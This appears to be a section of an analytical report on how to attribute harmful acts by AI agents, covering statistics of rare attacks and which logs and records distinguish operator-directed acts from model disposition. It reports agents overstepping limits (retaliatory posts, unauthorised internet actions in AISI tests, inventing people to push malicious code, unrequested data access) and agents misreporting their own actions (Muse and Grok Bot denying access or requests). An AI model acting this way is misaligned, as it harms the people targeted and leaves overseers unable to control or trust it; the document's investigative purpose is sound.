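A model can produce no attacks in a test and still attack occasionally. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 200 runs without an attack is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. So 0 attacks in 200 runs is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of about 1.5%, or one run in 67. Dividing 3 by the number of attack-free runs gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 3/200. If a thousand agents a week had code rejected, a rate of 1.5% would mean fifteen attacks a week.

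In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents estimated figures for an audit while a chief financial officer pushed for the number that management preferred. Several models did not lower their estimate for him in any trial. The paper rightly gives an upper limit on the rate, which is below 2%, because seeing no cases in a limited number of trials doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

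Ruling out an attack rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 simulated rejections without an attack for each combination of file and model. It may be more practical to look for conditions in which attacks are common, such as a harsher rejection or a more combative file, and then study how quickly the rate falls as those conditions become milder.

### Rare attacks and famous cases

Rates this low matter because agents submit so much code. Suppose that one rejection in 10,000 provokes a public attack, and that agents receive 50,000 rejections in a year. The expected number of attacks is then five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The public would hear about some of the five and nothing about the other 49,995 rejections. The matplotlib case therefore shows that such an attack is possible, but not whether agents attack after one rejection in a hundred or one in 10,000.

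*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of publicly reported incidents, has the same limitation. Its entry on matplotlib also says that "strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting" appears to explain the attack. That leaves out the explanation Shambaugh partly favours, a combative persona file written without malice.

We can learn a little from the number of reported cases. If the invented rate of 0.5% for the default file were real, 50,000 rejections would produce about 250 attacks. We don't know of that many, so either the real rate is much lower, most attacks go unnoticed, or few of the agents had both a blog and permission to post.

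It is also unclear which rejections to count. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had closed 38.8% of the rejected requests in its sample without explanation. Rejections of an agent for being an AI are rarer and perhaps more provocative. If only 500 of the 50,000 rejections were for that reason, and all five attacks followed one of them, the rate would be one in 100 for those rejections and one in 10,000 overall. Both rates would be correct, but the higher one is more relevant to an operator whose agent is about to submit code to a project that bans agents.

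Moltbook offers rough evidence that agents typically don't respond to criticism. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that the original author came back to a thread after a challenge in 0.9% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 32% to 51% on Reddit. An agent that never returns can't retaliate in the thread. But MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to check its mentions and respond, so it was more likely to get into a quarrel from the start.

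Famous cases can also mislead people about persona files. If one rejected agent in 100 had a file like MJ Rathbun's, and the invented rates of 6% and 0.5% still applied, then in 10,000 rejections the 100 agents with combative files would produce six attacks and the other 9,900 would produce about 50. Roughly nine attacks in ten would come from agents with ordinary files, even though a combative file makes an attack twelve times as likely. A developer who responded to the matplotlib case only by training the model to resist combative personas would fail to address most of the attacks.

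A low attack rate in reruns wouldn't show that the operator ordered the attack, because such orders may be rarer still. Suppose a model attacks unasked after one in 10,000 rejections, while operators order a smear after one in 100,000 and the agent always obeys. Unasked attacks would then be ten times as common as ordered ones. Reruns can estimate only the first rate, and nobody knows the second. For any particular attack, what the operator actually sent is better evidence.

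## Session logs and other records that could settle a case

In a few cases, the operator's instructions and the session logs are known. People soon learned from these records what the humans had asked for, but continued to argue about the model.

### The AI Village emails

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for decades of work. Pike posted the email online with a furious reply. The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", so some people blamed Anthropic, which makes that model but had no part in sending it.

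The operator was AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage. Since April 2025 it has given a group of agents computers, a shared chat and a goal that changes from time to time, and anyone can replay what they did. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used those records to work out what had happened. He couldn't easily find the email to Pike on the replay page, so he saved all the data the page loads, which seemed to include full transcripts. He then had a coding agent pull out every entry about Pike and put them in order.

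AI Village's goal for the day was "Do random acts of kindness," with no mention of email, programmers or Pike. In the transcript, the agent reports that it has found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, and six minutes later that it has written and sent the message. Pike was its third recipient that morning, after the designers of two other programming languages, and it was already considering a fourth. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, working on the same goal, sent a thank-you note to the Carpentries, an educational charity.

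The humans chose the goal, but the agent chose the method and the recipient, so the email was undirected if the test is whether a human named the target. The operators still had a large part in it, because they had given each agent an email account and knew how the agents used them. In November they had published a post about Claude agents sending about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most of those emails contained errors or inventions, and most of the addresses were made up. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, told Willison that the operators should probably have changed the agents' prompt then. After Pike's complaint, they told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and Binksmith said the agents were complying so far.

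The records are weaker evidence about disposition. Across the two episodes, six models from two companies emailed strangers, so the habit isn't peculiar to Opus 4.5. But the agents shared goals and a chat, and one agent's idea could easily have spread to the others. Email is also an obvious choice for an agent that is trying to be kind and has a Gmail account but can't act physically. If a single instruction did stop the emails, the tendency was easy to override, though Binksmith was reporting on the first day of the new rule.

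### The UK institute's cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour.

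On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. Staff then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and by hand. They found 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a real maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

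| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 21% of runs and 3% is weaker evidence of a problem with Mythos 5 than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so the nine runs may reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions to break out of the task. Some of the other models may also have lacked the skill to get that far. A fair comparison would need new runs in which no agent could find anything left from an earlier run.

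The records show that AISI asked the agents to solve the challenge and never told them to deceive anyone. In a number of runs, however, AISI mistakenly gave the agent a faulty prompt, which led it to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks this mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still behaved this way.

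Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people* quotes Anthropic as replying on X that the prompts "did not impose any specific restrictions on how the internet should be used". Anthropic added that the missing safeguards made the test unrepresentative of its production models. OpenAI likewise said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

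Anthropic is right about the prompts, and AISI agrees. In its technical report, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI wrote that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". The Hindustan Times article opens by saying that the models "ignored parameters", but the statement it quotes further down contradicts this.

The point about safeguards is weaker. Removing a filter that blocks dangerous behaviour can explain how far an attempt got, but not why the model made it. Unless the tested version also differed in its training, Anthropic's customers are using a model with the same tendency and a filter in front of it. AISI, however, says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

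The logs also don't settle whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the technical report as calling this uncertain. A diagram he reproduces from the report suggests that the agent mistook the software project for part of the challenge. It also summarises some of the agent's reasoning, which shows that the agent was trying to make its invented supporter look independent. That is good evidence that it planned to deceive somebody, but a model can also plan to deceive a character in an exercise. AISI describes its findings on this as mixed.

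In October 2026, agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research non-profit, during an experiment by the testing company Trajectory Labs. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, Trajectory Labs said it had set an impossible task and had "often" told the agents "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". "Often" implies that some runs left the phrase out. If so, the company's logs could show whether the agents attacked as frequently in those runs. That would be a rough test of how much the instruction contributed.

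### Why breaking an instruction is stronger evidence

In both AI Village and the AISI tests, no rule prohibited what the agents did. Without a rule, a model must guess what its operator would accept, and a well-meaning model can guess wrong. If the operator has clearly prohibited the action, a wrong guess is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when nobody has mentioned emailing strangers, a considerate model does it in 30 runs out of 100 and a pushy model in 60. Someone who thought the two models equally likely and then saw such an email would raise the probability of the pushy model from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the operator has prohibited such emails, and the considerate model sends one in 1 run out of 100, perhaps by mistake, while the pushy model does so in 20. The same email would then raise the probability from 50% to 95%.

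A log can show that a model disobeyed an instruction only if the instruction was in its prompt when it acted. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that an agent was deleting a Meta safety director's emails against her wishes. If she had told it not to, the program may have since dropped her message from the prompt to save space, or the message may have still been there and the model acted against it. The complete prompt from that moment would show which happened, whereas her recollection could only establish what she typed.

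The instruction also has to be specific, and no other instruction can contradict it. In MJ Rathbun's case, the rule in the persona file was vague, and if OpenClaw's default rule about asking before posting was still in AGENTS.md that night, the operator's "dont ask me" replies contradicted that default.

### Muse and Grok Bot

Two products that were in the news in November 2026 show how hard it is to tell disobedience from bad design without the logs.

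Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent, in September. It is modeled on OpenClaw and keeps working while its user is away, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Reuters later reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done unasked, and The Straits Times published its report as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. In one post, an employee who used Muse for fishing weather said it had added two bank account balances to its usual message, though he had never discussed banking with it. Meta said many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were invented or belonged to somebody else.

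Someone with the session log could probably tell within minutes whether Muse invented the figure $2,722.58. If a tool returned the figure before Muse wrote its message, the data came from a real source. If the figure first appears in the model's own text, the model most likely invented it. Either finding would be bad for Meta, but the two problems need different fixes.

In Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a mensajes y datos sensibles* (2026), a member of the Meta team behind Muse says the agent seemed to be inventing messages because its instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions. If that is right, Meta asked for a message and the model made one up when there was nothing to report. Rerunning those sessions without that instruction would test this explanation. The tester would need the same version of the agent, since Meta says its employees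 use different versions from the public.

Another employee said that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she didn't remember giving it access to. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute to reproduce this. When the testers asked it to, Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone through the notification access that users grant during set-up. The test shows that Muse had access, but doesn't explain why it used that access without being asked.

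Muse's own account of its access was unreliable. In September it told Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., that it could not see his chat histories. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he then found it copying the message database on his Mac and that it had already reached row 187,462. Meta later blamed a bug, according to Infobae. Copying a database row by row seems like something the surrounding program would do, in which case the model may never have initiated it.

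The behavior of Grok Bot, xAI's assistant for businesses, at first looks like disobedience. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two of these bots, on the accounts of NewCore employees, made 31 requests for company data in five days without anyone asking. One employee turned down four offers of recurring check-ins in an afternoon. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* quotes the bot's reply: "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins." The next morning the bot tried every application it had ever been connected to.

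NewCore sells the gateway that held back and logged these requests. Its announcement recommends that companies buy that kind of protection, so NewCore gains if readers are alarmed. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* (2026) points out that nobody has publicly verified the logs. But xAI confirmed the background activity, so the requests are probably real.

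The scope of the employee's refusal is less clear than the headlines suggest. He or she declined routines that the bot offered in the chat. xAI's servers were starting separate background check-ins, which no user or administrator could turn off until 12 November. The bot promised to stop offering routines, which did not cover check-ins. Yet Daily Caller News Foundation quotes a NewCore blog post saying the owner "told the bot four times not to act on its own", which would be a much broader instruction. The four messages would show which description is right. The prompt that starts a check-in would also help. If it tells the model to look through every connected application, the model was following xAI's instructions.

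The evidence so far fits an intrusive default setting better than misalignment, which is what NewCore calls the behaviour. The bot's denial has a similar explanation. When asked directly, it falsely said that it had made no requests, but according to SocialMag, NewCore itself thinks the background turns were probably missing from the history the model could consult.

### Which records to ask for

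The Grok Bot owners could read their own chat history and still not see what the bot had done, because the only record of the requests was in NewCore's gateway. An investigator should therefore ask for more than "the chat", and for a period that starts well before the incident. These are the main records:

- The operator's direct messages to the agent, including any sent through WhatsApp or Telegram. These separate a directed act from an undirected one. An order to retaliate if somebody rejects the agent's code may be days older than the attack.
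- The session log, with complete prompts, tool requests and results. It shows whether the post followed an operator's message, a timer or text from a stranger, so it can also expose prompt injection. It should include sessions that a server or timer started.
- Dated versions of the persona file, the operating instructions, the memory files and the scheduled jobs. These separate what the operator wrote from what the agent added. The dates matter because a prompt can be harmful for only a few hours, as with the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.
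- The exact model name for each session. It tells an experimenter what to rerun, and a single name for the whole agent isn't enough when timer sessions may use a different model.
- Records from the model provider, the company that runs the model and charges for its use. These are useful mainly because the operator can't edit them.
- Records from the services that the agent used, such as GitHub or an email company. They can show when the account acted and, sometimes, from which machine.

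The session log is the most useful single record an operator can hand over. OpenClaw puts the persona file and the operator's message into the prompt, so a full log of the right session contains the most relevant parts of the other records.

### Checking that the records are genuine

Someone who comes forward as the operator may be an impostor. Shambaugh addressed this in one of the posts linked from the AI Incident Database. He asked whoever ran MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key in a private message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which normally only a person with access to the account can do.

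Someone who claims to run an agent could be asked to make it post a particular phrase. But if the agent answers strangers, anyone might get it to repeat the phrase by leaving a comment, much as Scott Alexander suspected had happened with the fake "Grok" account on Moltbook. Asking the claimant to stop the agent for an agreed hour would be a stricter test. Neither test shows that the claimant controlled the agent on the night of the attack, or that the files they send are genuine.

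A file's version history can help settle a case if part of it was outside the operator's control. Git, the version-control program that many operators use, gives every saved version a hash, which is a code calculated from the files, the date and the previous version's hash. Changing a line in an old version changes its hash and the hashes of all later versions. The dates prove little by themselves, because Git takes them from a clock that the operator can set. But if GitHub or anyone else had a copy of the latest hash before the incident, the operator can't have rewritten the earlier history without producing a hash that doesn't match that copy.

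A history that exists only on the operator's machine is much weaker evidence, because the operator could forge it in an afternoon. For example, they could create a mild persona file with a January date, then add a combative line dated February and attribute it to the agent.

The provider's records are the best check on a session log. If the provider kept the full request, the investigator can compare the operator's log with the persona file and the message that started the turn, exactly as the model received them. If the provider kept only billing data, the investigator can still learn which model ran, when, and roughly how much text went in. If the provider billed 9,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) for a request, but the operator's version of the prompt comes to 6,000, that version is probably missing something, possibly the operator's message.

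Recipients also have records. The email in Pike's inbox was marked 5:43 a.m., and the AI Village log records that it was sent at 18:43 UTC. The two times match if the inbox used a time zone eleven hours ahead of UTC, such as Sydney's in December. Anyone forging the log would have to get such details right for every email and post in it.

Timestamps written by a program are more reliable than dates written by a model. The agent that emailed Pike headed its progress table "Day 268", but the replay page Willison used for the same day is numbered 265.

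### Selective disclosure, privacy and deletion

An operator can mislead people with genuine records, for example by publishing a mild persona file and leaving out the chat message that ordered the attack. The AI Village records are unusually trustworthy in this respect because the project publishes its agents' activity by default. To mislead people this way, its operators would have had to start hiding things before they knew anyone would complain.

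By contrast, AISI chose which samples to publish, and it has some stake in how people judge its test design. It plans an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For a private operator, a reasonable substitute is to let someone both sides trust read the whole log, then publish the relevant part with the start and end times. Gaps in a log are often visible, for example when the agent answers a message that isn't there.

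An operator's refusal to publish any logs is only weak evidence of guilt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, and that 90% of guilty operators and 40% of innocent ones would refuse to release their logs. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt to 36%. If 80% of innocent operators would refuse, it rises only to 22%. I think the 80% figure is more realistic than it sounds, given what the logs contain.

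The log of an agent that manages somebody's email contains that person's private information, passwords, and messages from people who never agreed to the logging.

Redaction can solve much of the privacy problem. AISI replaced the names of accounts and people with labels such as "PERSON_C", so readers can follow who did what without learning anyone's identity. Before quoting the AI Village transcripts, Willison removed the address that the agent had found for Pike. Whoever redacts a log should keep the timestamps and note the length of each removed passage, so that a deleted instruction doesn't look the same as a deleted phone number.

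Deleting records does more damage, and people often do it with good intentions. When MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's server after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, the session logs were probably lost unless the operator had copied them. It would have been better to ask the operator to stop the agent and copy the disk before deleting anything. GitHub and AISI also removed the public traces left by the test agents, which protected other users but took away material that outsiders could have examined. People harmed by an agent can preserve such evidence by saving the pages before reporting them.

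With the server gone, provider records may be the only independent evidence left in the matplotlib case. The operator switched between companies, so one company's records might show no activity while the agent was running on another company's model. To check whether the records cover all 59 hours, an investigator would need the full list of accounts and the records from each company. For the attack itself, the records of the company that served that session might be enough, if they still exist. The operator could ask for them and remain anonymous to the public.

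### Matching findings to explanations

The findings below are only as good as the checks on the records behind them.

| Finding | Explanation it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The log covers the whole period and contains no request to publish the post | A person posted it by hand | The agent posted from a session outside the log |
| Before the post, the operator named the target or approved a draft | Directed act | Somebody forged or inserted the message |
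| The complete log contains no such message | Undirected act | The operator gave the order through another channel |
| The combative line is in the first saved version of the persona file | The operator or the framework's authors wrote it | The operator backdated the history |
| The log shows the agent adding the line | Self-editing | The operator had asked for a rewrite |
| The agent read a stranger's instructions just before acting on them | Prompt injection | The operator planted the text |
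| A clear rule against the act was in the prompt | A failure by the model in that session | Another instruction overrode the rule, or the failure is rare |
| Reruns with many different instructions produce the same act | The model's disposition | The reruns share some other cue |
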